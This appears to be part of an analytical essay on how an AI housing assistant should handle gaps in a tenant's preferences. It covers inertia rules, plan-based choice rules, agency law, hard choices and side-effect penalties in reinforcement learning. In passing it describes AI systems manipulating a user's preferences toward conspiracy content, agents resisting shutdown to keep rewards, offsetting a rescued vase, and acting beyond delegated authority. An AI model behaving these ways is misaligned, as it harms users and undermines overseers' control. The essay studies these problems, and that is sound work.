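The online essay *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability* describes people's aversion to trading incomparable items as sensible, because a series of such trades can easily leave them with something worse. A reader objected that the trades could just as easily leave them with something better.

The reader's point also applies to the flats. This time the tenant lives in A, and B is available. B's landlord also owns A-plus but lets it only to existing tenants, so the tenant would have to live in B first. B and A are unranked, so an assistant that applies inertia one offer at a time refuses B, and the tenant never gets A-plus. At every weight, the tenant ends up with 0.2 less than they could have had. If the assistant flipped a coin at each choice, the tenant would get A-plus one time in four. Under the newest-listing rule, which did badly in the first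 chain, the tenant would get it every time.

The two chains are mirror images, so we need some reason to think the first is more common or more harmful before preferring inertia. The reader who raised the objection suggests that people who offer trades tend to be more experienced than those who receive them, so the trades on offer are disproportionately bad. That seems right when an assistant is dealing with a letting agent who has worked out how the assistant breaks ties. It is less convincing when the assistant is reading public listings, where no one chose the order of the flats with this tenant in mind.

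The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell use the second kind of chain to argue against leaving gaps open. Their essay "Why Not Subagents?" models an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto. The tenant's committee could have two members, one with w = 0.3 and the other with w = 0.7. The second member vetoes the move to B, because the score at w = 0.7 would fall from 6.5 to 4.5. But both members would gain from reaching A-plus, so both would benefit from agreeing beforehand not to use the veto. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps gains by committing to fill them.

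An assistant that used the admissible weight w = 0.49 would accept both moves, since A scores 5.45, B scores 5.55 and A-plus scores 5.65. But it would keep using that weight afterwards. If the tenant were later living in S and B came up, the assistant would move them, because B scores 5.55 and S only 5.0. The tenant has no preference between those flats, and having adopted the weight to get from A to A-plus doesn't give the assistant a good reason to act as though the tenant preferred B.

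### Planning ahead and remembering refusals

Thornley and Sami Petersen have each proposed rules that avoid these losses without filling the gaps. They write about AI systems with gaps in their own preferences, but an assistant could apply the same rules to gaps in its principal's preferences. They think the committee's mistake is to consider each step without considering where the steps lead.

Thornley's rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. If it has turned down some option X, it will not choose any option that it strictly disprefers to X. In the first chain, a tenant who moves to B has turned down A-plus. A is worse than A-plus, so the assistant refuses A and the tenant stays in B. The rule does not settle the first choice, so the assistant can still toss a coin between A-plus and B.

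The rule helps less in the second chain, because the assistant has not yet turned anything down when B comes up, so it may either move to B or stay in A. Looking ahead helps if the assistant expects to go on from B to A-plus, because it can then compare A-plus with A at the start and see that it should move. But if it expects to toss another coin in B, it might end up staying there, so it has no decisive reason to leave A.

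Thornley proves that an agent following this rule never has to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will receive, and it can predict its own later choices. If the rule and the agent's preferences together excluded every option at some later stage, each of those options would be worse than something available earlier, and an agent with foresight would not have made the choices that led to that stage.

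The assumption that the offers are known in advance matters. Suppose a tenant turns down A-plus for B, the landlord of B unexpectedly ends the lease, and A is then the only flat available. A literal reading of the rule forbids taking A because it is worse than A-plus, but having no home would be worse than living in A. An assistant should therefore apply the rule only to refusals it made knowing what would follow.

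Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans instead of single steps. It builds on a rule for single choices from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule removes every option the agent likes less than another, then every option the agent values equally with a removed one. Petersen's rule permits a plan that passes this test among the plans still open, provided that no plan that was open earlier was better.

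At the start of the first chain, the tenant's plans lead to A-plus, B or A. The plan that leads to A is ruled out because A-plus is better than A, and it remains ruled out after the tenant has moved to B. In the second chain, staying in A is ruled out for the same reason, so the assistant has to move the tenant to B. From there it may go on to A-plus or stop. This avoids the missed gain, but it is a little awkward because the assistant could end up moving its principal from A to B when the principal doesn't prefer B to A.

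Applying inertia to whole plans instead of single moves would deal with that. The assistant would keep the status quo unless some plan led to a unanimously better outcome, and would then complete that plan. In the second chain, only the plan that ends in A-plus qualifies. In the first chain, no plan qualifies, so the tenant stays put. The proof that inertia never leaves the tenant worse off still works when completed plans replace single moves.

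| How the assistant chooses | First chain, starting in A-plus | Second chain, starting in A |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at every unranked offer | A-plus 1/2, B 1/4, A 1/4 | A 1/2, B 1/4, A-plus 1/4 |
| Newest listing | A | A-plus |
| One weight throughout (w = 0.49) | A-plus | A-plus |
| Inertia, one offer at a time | A-plus | A |
| Memory of refusals, with a coin for whatever remains open | A-plus 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/4, A-plus 1/4 |
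| Petersen's rule | A-plus or B | A-plus or B |
| Inertia over whole plans | A-plus | A-plus |

Inertia over plans has two difficulties of its own. The first is that plans can fall through. If A-plus goes to someone else while the tenant is in B, the tenant has made a move that the rule would not have allowed by itself. Let q be the chance that A-plus is still available, and suppose the assistant judges plans by their expected score. At w = 0.7, setting out for A-plus is worth 6.7q + 4.5(1 − q), and staying in A is worth 6.5, so the plan is better only if q is above 10/11 (about 91 percent). A smaller chance is enough at lower weights, but unanimity requires the plan to be better at every weight, so the 91 percent threshold applies. With only 0.2 to gain, an assistant would rarely be sure enough to set out.

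The second is that the assistant has to remember why the tenant is in B. If it takes B as the new status quo, it will find A-plus and B unranked and stop halfway. It has to keep comparing outcomes with A until it has finished the plan. Seamus Bradley recounts an objection to this kind of reasoning from Adam Elga, who finds it problematic that what a person may rationally do on Tuesday should depend on whether Tuesday's choice is part of a longer sequence, when the decision is otherwise the same. The objection would be serious if the plan overrode one of the tenant's preferences, but the plan only settles the choice between B and A-plus, which those preferences leave open.

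Wentworth raises a different doubt about whether gaps survive under Petersen's rule. An agent that chooses a plan at the start and follows it will behave from then on much as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replies that what matters is which plans were acceptable at the outset. He imagines a mule that cannot compare hay with water and sets off towards one of them. Anyone watching can predict where it will end up, but the mule could just as well have gone the other way. He concedes that when unforeseen options turn up, the agent's past choices can force it to choose one of two options it cannot compare, though he proves limits on how far this goes.

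The practical difference for an assistant is in its next decision. After carrying out a plan to reach A-plus, it can still treat B and S as unranked, but if it filled the gaps in the tenant's preferences by adopting w = 0.49, it has to rank them.

### If the tenant's weightings change

All these guarantees depend on a fixed range of weights, but a tenant's range may shift if they change jobs, have a child or get tired of trains. Inertia still works if the changes are moderate enough that some weight stays admissible throughout. Every move the assistant accepted was an improvement at that weight, so the tenant ends at least as well off, judged by that weight, as they began. Learning more about the tenant, which narrows the range, does no harm either, because a move that was better at every weight in the wider range is also better at every weight in the narrower one.

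The guarantee fails if no weight remains admissible throughout. Suppose the tenant lives in S and a flat comes up that scores 10 for cheapness and 4 for commute. With weights on cheapness from 0.3 to 0.7, it scores between 5.8 and 8.2 overall, so the assistant accepts it. The tenant then starts a job with early shifts and cares almost only about the commute, with weights on cheapness between 0 and 0.1. At those weights the cheap flat scores at most 4.6. S is no longer available, but another flat scores 4.9 on both counts, so the assistant moves the tenant again. Each move was an improvement at every weight admissible at the time, but the tenant now has a flat that is worse than S at every weight.

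It isn't clear that the assistant did anything wrong. The tenant had the low rent while low rent mattered, and after the change the second move was the best one available. Remembering refusals would have made things worse, because the tenant gave up S, and by the new weights both the cheap flat and its replacement are worse than S. Thornley's rule would therefore forbid both staying and moving. An assistant that uses such a rule has to disregard refusals from before the change.

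The assistant should also be ready to drop plans. If the tenant's new job begins while they are in B on the way to A-plus, B scores at least 7.5 and A-plus at most 3.7. The plan to move on made sense only while the tenant's preferences left the choice between B and A-plus open, and they now favor B.

A further problem arises if moving changes what the tenant wants. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, says behavioural economists usually explain people's attachment to the status quo by letting their preferences change with what they own, which in effect treats the same person with different possessions as several different agents. He objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether a person's decisions leave them better or worse off. He considers the alternative that their preferences are incomplete and stay the same. If living in B made the tenant care mainly about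 commuting, their old preferences would leave A-plus and B unranked and their new ones would favour B, so there would be no single standard for judging that move. Going on to A would still be a mistake, because A is worse than A-plus by both the old preferences and the new.

An assistant may also change its principal's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI system that can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and he values the first exposure at −100. But that exposure makes him want more, and he values each later one at +100. A system that maximizes his total satisfaction, measured at each step by the preferences he has then, will expose him if it has more than two steps.

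Carroll and colleagues consider, as one remedy, a stricter form of inertia in which the system acts only if every set of preferences the person could come to have favours its whole course of action over doing nothing. Bob's original preferences rule out the conspiracy theories, so the system leaves him alone. The same test would have kept the tenant in S, since the cheap flat is worse than S by the weights the tenant later came to hold.

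But the test is very hard to pass. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining an AI system's goal when preferences can change, and find that each either risks influence the person wouldn't want or is so cautious that in many settings only inaction is acceptable. For a tenant who might one day hold any weight from 0 to 1, the assistant could accept only flats that were both cheaper and closer to work.

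## Is an arbitrary choice the assistant's to make?

An assistant that uses one fixed weight for every choice won't lead its principal through a cycle of trades, but the weight still has to be chosen. If a tenant with a gap between A and S tosses a coin and moves, nobody can complain, because the home and the decision are the tenant's own. If the assistant tosses the coin, or settles on w = 0.5 and gives notice on S, the tenant can fairly ask what entitled it to decide that way.

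### The argument from authority

The assistant may give notice and sign leases only because the tenant lets it, and the tenant lets it in order to get what they want. Where there is a gap, nothing the tenant wants favours A over S, so any reason to choose A must come from elsewhere, such as a tie-break a developer wrote or a leaning the model acquired in training. The tenant never agreed to live by either, so the assistant should not move them.

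This argument does not depend on the tenant losing anything. Suppose a letting company paid the developer to break ties in favour of its flats, and the assistant did so once, between two flats the tenant had not ranked. The tenant would be no worse off by their own preferences, yet most people would think the assistant had been disloyal. Unlike the money pump, the argument from authority can explain why.

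The argument is weaker when the tenant has a preference that the assistant doesn't know. A guess based on the tenant's past choices is then at least an attempt to follow that preference.

American law on human agents starts from a similar idea. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. The agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to do it, based on what the principal has said or done. A textbook on Open Casebook gives the example of an administrative assistant who reads a magazine article, buys the boss a $5 coffee and has the seller bill the boss. The assistant probably lacked actual authority, because the idea came from the magazine, not the boss. But the textbook also raises the question of whether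 appointing someone as an administrative assistant might itself imply permission to fetch coffee.

### Small choices and room for discretion

Much of what people delegate is too trivial for anyone to worry about who has the authority to decide. In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser said that people choose when their preferences favour one option and pick when they are indifferent. Sunstein, who describes the paper in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks that picking is often easier, and that even government officials, who act for other people, sometimes do well to pick.

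Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of apparently identical sweets. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. An assistant sent to fetch a sweet should bring one back even if it has no reason to take one rather than another. The inertia rule would allow any of the sweets, so the assistant has to pick. Its leanings do no harm because the principal values the sweets equally.

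That defence of picking covers indifference, and philosophers disagree about whether it extends to gaps. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers a choice between a cheaper holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. He thinks it entirely appropriate to pick one arbitrarily, even for someone who has a gap between them. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, holds that when two options are on a par, the way they compare never makes it permissible to flip a coin. Chang (2017) allows that even small choices, such as a dessert or a toaster oven, can be hard in this sense.

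The disagreement matters less for an assistant than for someone choosing for themselves. Chang distinguishes how the options compare from outside considerations, such as which choice would save the most time, and saving time is a large part of why people delegate. Someone whose preferences don't settle the choice between two toasters may still clearly prefer not to be asked about it, and that preference authorises the assistant to pick one.

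Delegation can grant discretion over larger matters in the same way. *Decisions about Decisions* (2023) observes that some strategies spare people effort beforehand by passing the heavy burden of the eventual decision to others. A tenant who says "find me somewhere by Friday, I can't look at another listing" is using such a strategy. If the assistant came back on Friday with two unranked flats and asked for guidance, it would be handing back the work the tenant was trying to avoid.

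The law also allows for this. The Restatement, as quoted in Open Casebook, gives an agent authority to take actions that the principal's words or conduct imply, and actions necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In the textbook's example, an agent is told to fix some brakes, and ordering the necessary parts is plainly closer to what the principal asked for than opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

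So the tenant's instruction matters as much as the tenant's preferences. If a tenant with no home says "find me a flat and sign for it", and only A and B are available, the assistant has to pick one to carry out the instruction, so it has discretion over how to make the change. If a tenant living in S says "move me if something better comes up", the instruction doesn't cover a move to A, because A isn't better, and the assistant has no discretion over whether to make a change. The argument from authority therefore supports inertia only in the second case.

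Many instructions are less clear than these. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. He asks whether the agent may use any platform that turns a profit or whether the instruction carries implicit limits, and the broad goal alone does not answer that. The comparison with human agents is also only an analogy, since the Restatement defines agency as a relationship to which both sides consent, and it is doubtful that a program can consent.

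### Is staying put any different?

An assistant that keeps the tenant in S is also following a rule that somebody else wrote, and the tenant's preferences don't support staying any more than moving. If developers may not use a tie-breaking rule to send the tenant to A, it is hard to see why they may use an inertia rule to keep the tenant in S.

This objection is right about the preferences, but the assistant needs the tenant's authority to give notice, which ends one contract, or to sign a lease, which creates another. It needs no such authority to leave the lease alone. This difference disappears once the tenant has asked the assistant to do something. For example, an insurance broker who has agreed to renew a policy and lets it lapse can't excuse the lapse by saying they did nothing.

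Medicine shows that inaction need not be the default when a principal's wishes are unknown. If a patient can't decide, a relative or an appointed surrogate normally follows any wishes the patient has expressed. If there are none, that person tries to work out what the patient would have chosen, or goes by the patient's best interests if there is too little evidence to tell. In an emergency, when nobody knows what the patient would want, doctors usually treat the patient. For example, hospital staff generally try to restart a patient's heart unless there is an order not to.

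That default protects the patient's chance to decide, even though it interferes with the course of events. Withholding treatment may settle the matter for good, while treatment often leaves the patient able to decide later. An assistant that followed the same principle would usually leave the tenant in S, because the tenant could still move later, but it would act to stop the tenant losing a home. Preserving the tenant's chance to decide is a better reason for staying than the fact that staying requires no action.

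The comparison is limited because a surrogate who knows nothing of the patient's wishes can still appeal to survival and relief from pain, which are good for nearly everyone. An assistant has no comparable standard for deciding how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth.

### What an optimiser cannot detect

An assistant can respect a gap in its principal's preferences only if it can recognise the gap. Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise such gaps, a limitation he calls the Identification Problem. He considers two ways of building an agent that pursues several objectives.

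In the first, scalarised optimisation, the agent weights each objective and adds up the results, as the assistant does when it adopts a single w. Each option then has a single score, which cannot represent a gap.

The second, Pareto optimisation, discards any option that another option beats on one objective and at least matches on the rest. If A and S are the only flats, both survive, since A is cheaper and S is closer to work. Both options also survive if A is replaced by a flat that scores 10 for cheapness and 4.9 for commute, although that flat beats S by at least 1.4 points at every admissible weight. A and B would both survive for a tenant with an exact weight of 0.5, who is indifferent between them. Two options can therefore both survive whether the tenant prefers one, is indifferent between them or has a gap in their preferences.

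Measuring the agent's uncertainty doesn't help either. An agent may assign nearly equal probabilities to two actions because they are equally good or because it lacks information, so, as Wang points out, a near-even split doesn't show that the choice is hard.

He gives three reasons why this matters:

- People who value both fairness and efficiency rarely think that one exact set of weights is correct, yet a scalarised agent can't run without one.
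- People may be right to distrust an agent that finds nothing hard. Wang takes up Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the student had found the choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him.
- Records of past choices, like forced comparisons, do not separate preferences from mere picks.

The second reason is the weakest, as Wang partly concedes. People have long let ordinary software make decisions for them without expecting it to find those decisions hard. But he thinks the problem is more pressing with AI agents, which are more general and less closely supervised.

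The argument also applies less directly to assistants built on language models. Wang accepts that such a model can explain at length why a choice is hard, but he regards it as playing the part of a decision-maker. He says no study has shown that these models can distinguish a gap from indifference or uncertainty. This may matter less than he suggests when the model is talking to its principal. Unlike an optimiser with no one to ask, it can ask the tenant whether the slightly better flat, A-plus, would settle the choice.

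His proposed remedy is an ensemble of reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers one option to another only if every model scores it higher. It is indifferent if every model scores the options equally, and it treats the choice as hard if the models' rankings differ. This builds the unanimity test into the agent. Two models, at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, would be enough to apply it to the tenant's flats. Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

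The ensemble doesn't show whether the tenant's preferences have a gap or the assistant just doesn't know them, since the same range of weights can describe either. Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, an established engineering method, partly because that method assumes a correct set of weights exists. But whether one exists depends on the tenant, and the models' disagreement doesn't settle it.

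The other difficulty is that someone has to choose the models. If the developer used only weights between 0.45 and 0.55, A would score higher than S in every model, by 0.25 to 0.75 points. The assistant would give notice on S without recognizing that the choice was hard. The developer's leaning would have decided the matter as surely as a tie-break, but less visibly.

### When there is no time to ask

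According to Wang, an agent that has recognised a hard choice can defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice for itself. Chang favours deferring. Wang quotes her as writing that the machine "should halt its processing and await human input".

Wang replies that this can't be a general rule. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices on a single journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and create serious hazards. He thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading and some medical and military uses. The case for handing a choice back is stronger when such choices are rare and there is time to wait for an answer. Choices about moving house are usually like this, so his concession does little to justify picking by a housing assistant.

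Even when an agent has to act at once, somebody can authorise its tie-break beforehand, as one of Wang's own examples suggests. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers across the United States. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients better access but means longer journeys for the organs. The researchers recorded how each policy affected deaths, regional differences and transport distances, identified the policies that others beat outright, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers, who have the standing to make it. Once officials adopt a policy, it ranks patients automatically whenever a liver arrives, so nobody has to debate the trade-off while an organ is waiting.

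Wang contrasts this with driving software, where engineers set the weights through test scenarios and no one claims that the result is a defensible view of how to distribute risk. A principal who tells a shopping assistant "if in doubt, take the cheaper one" does on a small scale what the policymakers did. The instruction covers cases where the principal has no preference between two products, so it answers the argument from authority.

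### Can an assistant commit for someone?

The remaining possibility is that the assistant turns a hard choice into an easy one. According to Chang, people can do this for themselves. She distinguishes reasons that the world gives us, such as the rent and the length of a journey, from reasons that we create by putting our will behind something. When the first kind leaves two options on a par, a person can commit to one of them. For example, a tenant who commits to having free evenings then has more reason than before to take B, which is close to work.

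A person can also drift, by taking the easiest path or the one that will please their parents. Chang thinks drifting is rational too, because it goes against none of the reasons the person already had. But what people do in hard choices helps make them who they are, and in *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, she says that merely drifting "would be a shame".

In the same interview, she compares AI systems that decide for us to well-meaning parents who choose a child's career, spouse and city. These choices need not be bad, but someone who followed their parents in everything would become the person the parents wanted and give up part of their own agency.

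Cherwell reports Chang's view that machines can't exercise the power to commit for us, and Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots can't use such powers to settle hard choices. A more basic obstacle is that, on Chang's account, the new reason comes from the tenant's own will, so nobody else, not even a close friend, can supply it.

She also distinguishes commitments from promises. A promise is made to someone else and depends on their accepting it, while a commitment needs no one else. An assistant with the right authority can sign a lease in the tenant's name, which is a kind of promise to the landlord, but it can't commit to having free evenings on the tenant's behalf. If the assistant moves the tenant to B, the tenant is bound by the lease but has only drifted there, without committing to what B offers.

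Wang does not rely on Chang's theory of reasons, but his account of resolving a choice supports the same conclusion. In his sense, an agent resolves a hard choice by deliberating until it forms a preference it did not have before. He doubts that current AI agents can do this, because they can't revise their own objectives as freely as people do, and he thinks it might be dangerous to let them. Even if an assistant could do it safely, it would not help. An assistant that deliberated until it preferred B would have changed its own objectives, but the tenant's preferences would still not settle the choice.

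The practical point depends only on the claim that a preference isn't the tenant's own unless the tenant forms it. This is weaker than the claim that an act of will can create a reason, which one may well doubt. The assistant can help by describing what life in each flat would be like, and can carry out the decision afterwards.

By this standard, inertia is also drifting. A tenant who stays in S because the assistant did nothing has not committed to S, and can still commit to A while it remains on the market.

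### One tie-break for a million tenants

One person's arbitrary choice affects only that person and those around them, but developers may give the same assistant to millions of people. Suppose a million tenants live in flats like S, each with a flat like A available and a gap between the two. An assistant that uses w = 0.41 moves all of them, because A leads by 0.05 points, while one that uses w = 0.39 moves none. A developer could therefore relocate a million households by adjusting a number that no tenant's preferences settle. No tenant could complain of being worse off by their own preferences, but rents and train services would change for everyone.

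People making the same choice for themselves would presumably vary more in what they chose. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, offer some evidence that language models' answers vary less than people's. They asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, putting 14 pairs of patients to each model 60 times. About 17 percent of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent for the eight models they list.

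The models also seldom chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference overall. Many of the models gave more weight to light drinking than to youth, whereas people tended to put youth first, so the models' firm answers did not simply follow majority opinion.

Training on human decisions only partly corrected this. After the researchers trained four models on 3,960 choices, some of them coin flips, the models expressed indecision much more often. But in more than 60 percent of the cases where the models were indecisive, the person had been decisive, and the models missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided.

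The experiment used models from 2024 and 2025 and had no principal with preferences to follow. Disagreement among many people also doesn't show that any one person's preferences leave the choice unsettled. Still, Dickerson and colleagues are right to compare a crowd with a single model, since a deployed system may answer the same kind of question many times. Their results make it hard to assume that a model's arbitrary choices will cancel out across its users.

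Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, treats picking and randomising as different ways to decide when reasons don't settle a choice. The difference between a fixed tie-break and a coin toss may not matter much for one tenant, but across a million tenants, about half would move with a fair coin, while all or none would move with a fixed weight. Randomising also requires choosing the odds. If the assistant drew each tenant's weight uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, about three quarters would move, because A beats S at any weight above 0.4.

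Under inertia, none of the million tenants would move, which avoids a mass relocation that nobody asked for. But inertia would favor landlords who already have tenants, because a landlord with an empty flat like A would have to make it better than S at every admissible weight to attract any of the million.

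## What counts as the status quo for an assistant?

Those million tenants stay where they are only if somebody keeps their leases in effect. Bewley's rule has an assistant compare each alternative with a baseline, the state or course of events that it treats as the status quo. The assistant cannot apply the rule until someone specifies the baseline.

*Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) describes the status quo option as doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision. These are the same for someone offered a bet, but they conflict for a tenant whose lease is about to run out, who has to renew it to stay.

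### A lease that ends on Friday

A year ago, when the tenant put the assistant in charge of their housing, they lived in a flat that scored 4 for cheapness and 4 for commute. The assistant moved them to S, which scores a full point higher however the two are weighted. The lease on S ends on Friday, and renewing it requires a signature, which the assistant has authority to give. A is on the market, and A and S are still unranked. A few months ago the tenant mentioned they meant to stay in S until the summer.

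There are at least five things the assistant could treat as the baseline.

| Baseline | What it is in this case | What the inertia rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| The present state | Living in S | Renewing S |
| The state when the task began | Living in the old flat | Renewing S or moving to A |
| What happens if the assistant does nothing from now on | No home from Saturday | Renewing S or moving to A |
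| What would have happened without the assistant | Probably still the old flat | Renewing S or moving to A |
| The tenant's standing plan | Staying in S until the summer | Renewing S until the summer |

A is allowed under three of the baselines because it is better than the old flat at every weight (it scores at least 4.5, against 4.0) and better than having no home. But S is also an improvement, and the rule gives no way to choose between the two. If the assistant then tosses a coin, it may move the tenant to A, which is the kind of move inertia was supposed to prevent.

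Treating the state at the start of the task as the status quo also removes the protection against a bad series of swaps, which came from comparing each new flat with the tenant's current one. If a new flat only has to beat the original one, the assistant may move the tenant from A-plus to A.

We partly have to guess what would have happened without the assistant. If the landlord had sold the old flat in June, the tenant would have had to move, and nobody knows where. Having an assistant that does nothing also differs from never having had one, because the tenant has stopped opening the landlord's letters. Without an assistant, the tenant would have opened them and signed the renewal.

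The assistant can't keep every feature of the present state, so someone has to decide which ones count as the status quo. Renewing the lease, for example, may change the rent and commit the tenant to another year. The tenant's standing plan helps because it settles how long the renewal should run. But the tenant may have made that plan before A came up, so having it doesn't mean they prefer S to A.

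The choice of baseline matters more when the tenant's preferences don't rank keeping something against losing it. Suppose the tenant rents a storage unit for £30 a month, and nothing the assistant knows settles whether the unit is worth the money. If the contract has to be renewed, the assistant renews it when the baseline is the present state and lets it lapse when the baseline is doing nothing. If the contract renews automatically, the tenant keeps the unit on either baseline. So if an assistant always treats doing nothing as the status quo, whoever drafted the contract decides such questions.

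### The same problem in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer who rewards an agent for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path. Nobody can list everything the agent should leave alone, so researchers tried subtracting a penalty for change:

total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state)

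The number β sets the weight of the penalty for change. A large enough task reward can outweigh any such penalty, whereas under the inertia rule a single admissible weighting can block a change. Both approaches need a baseline.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To define this world precisely, they imagine sending the switch-on signal through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI should then keep the world where the signal got through close to the world where it didn't.

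Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure distance. Their measure, relative reachability, counts the options that the agent has closed off. Let R(s, x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x: 1 if it is already there, less the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can't get there. If s is the actual state and b the baseline, then:

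distance = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Breaking a vase is costly on this measure because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how much of reward i the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and pursued reward i as well as possible from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing:

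penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

λ plays the same role as β, and the division cancels out the size of the auxiliary rewards. The idea is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also stays able to pursue the one its designer intended. In one test, five random reward functions were enough. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown, which increases their ability.

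### The vase on the conveyor belt

Researchers compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state the world was in when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would result if the agent, having acted as it did until now, did nothing at this step.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the test lasts 20 steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example replaces their penalty with a cruder one: the agent loses a point for every step at which the vase is broken in the actual world and intact in the baseline, or the other way round. It also assumes that the vase breaks at step 5 if the agent leaves it alone, and at step 8 if the agent takes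 it off and then puts it back.

| Baseline | Leave it on the belt | Take it off and keep it off | Take it off, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −16 | 50 | 37 |
| Inaction | 0 | 34 | 47 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 34 | 21 |

With the inaction baseline, the vase is broken from step 5 on, so an agent that saves it loses a point at each of the remaining 16 steps. The agent scores higher if it collects its 50 points and puts the vase back, which is called offsetting and loses it only 3 points. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 16 points once for changing what will happen to the vase, and would lose another 13 for putting it back, so it leaves the vase alone after saving it.

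The starting-state baseline does well here only because the designer wanted the vase saved. Suppose the belt instead carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent gets no reward for taking it off. If eating the sushi counts like breaking the vase, an agent with the starting-state baseline scores −16 for leaving the dish alone and 0 for removing it, so it removes the dish and the person can't eat it. With either of the other baselines, the scores are reversed. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines such interference as departing from the default course of events for some purpose other than the task.

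Experiments in small grid worlds mostly came out the same way. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure led agents to take the sushi. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led them to put the vase back. One exception was a version of relative reachability that ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state. It doesn't penalize rescuing the vase, because the vase can still be broken later and so no state becomes unreachable. Turner and colleagues ran seven agents through five tests, four of them based on other researchers' work, and only the full version of their method, with the stepwise baseline, passed them all.

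An assistant could interfere in the same way. Suppose the tenant cancels the storage unit themselves. An assistant that compares everything with how things were when its task began would treat the cancellation as a departure from that baseline and might rent the unit again.

### When doing nothing is a poor comparison

The stepwise baseline also has a weakness. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of what happens if it does nothing, so it gains nothing by closing the door. Their 2020 paper therefore goes back to measuring from the start, and relies on the task reward to keep a rescued vase off the belt.

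In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object to rewarding an agent for keeping its task done. The reward might be so large that the agent ignores harm it does afterwards, and it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They want a baseline that lets an agent undo steps it took only as a means, such as opening the door, but not the result the task was meant to achieve, such as saving the vase. They thought this needed a causal model of the task and left it as an open problem.

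This distinction is easier to draw for an assistant that takes its instructions in words. If the tenant asked to move to C, the assistant shouldn't move them back, but it should recover the spare key it lent to the letting agent during the move.

Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point to a car on a highway, which will probably crash if the agent driving it stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that if the default is a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, with the lease on S, almost any flat is an improvement when the baseline is having no home, so a bad baseline makes the inertia rule permissive instead of cautious. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline for the car, though they think it hard to define one for every task. The equivalent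 for housing is the tenant's standing plan, which the assistant can ask about.

More fundamentally, these baselines fit an assistant badly because they don't account for its responsibility for what happens by default. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explains in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that the baseline stands for what happens by default, not for what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause. If someone dies while an agent is doing nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact. That makes sense for a robot carrying a box, but an assistant that has taken on the tenant's renewals is responsible for a lapse, much as a broker is, even though the lapse is what happens by default.

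### What has followed

The problem arises again with assistants built on language models, which can edit files, send messages and spend money. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the attainable-utility penalty to such agents. They use deferring or doing nothing as the baseline and break ties in its favor.

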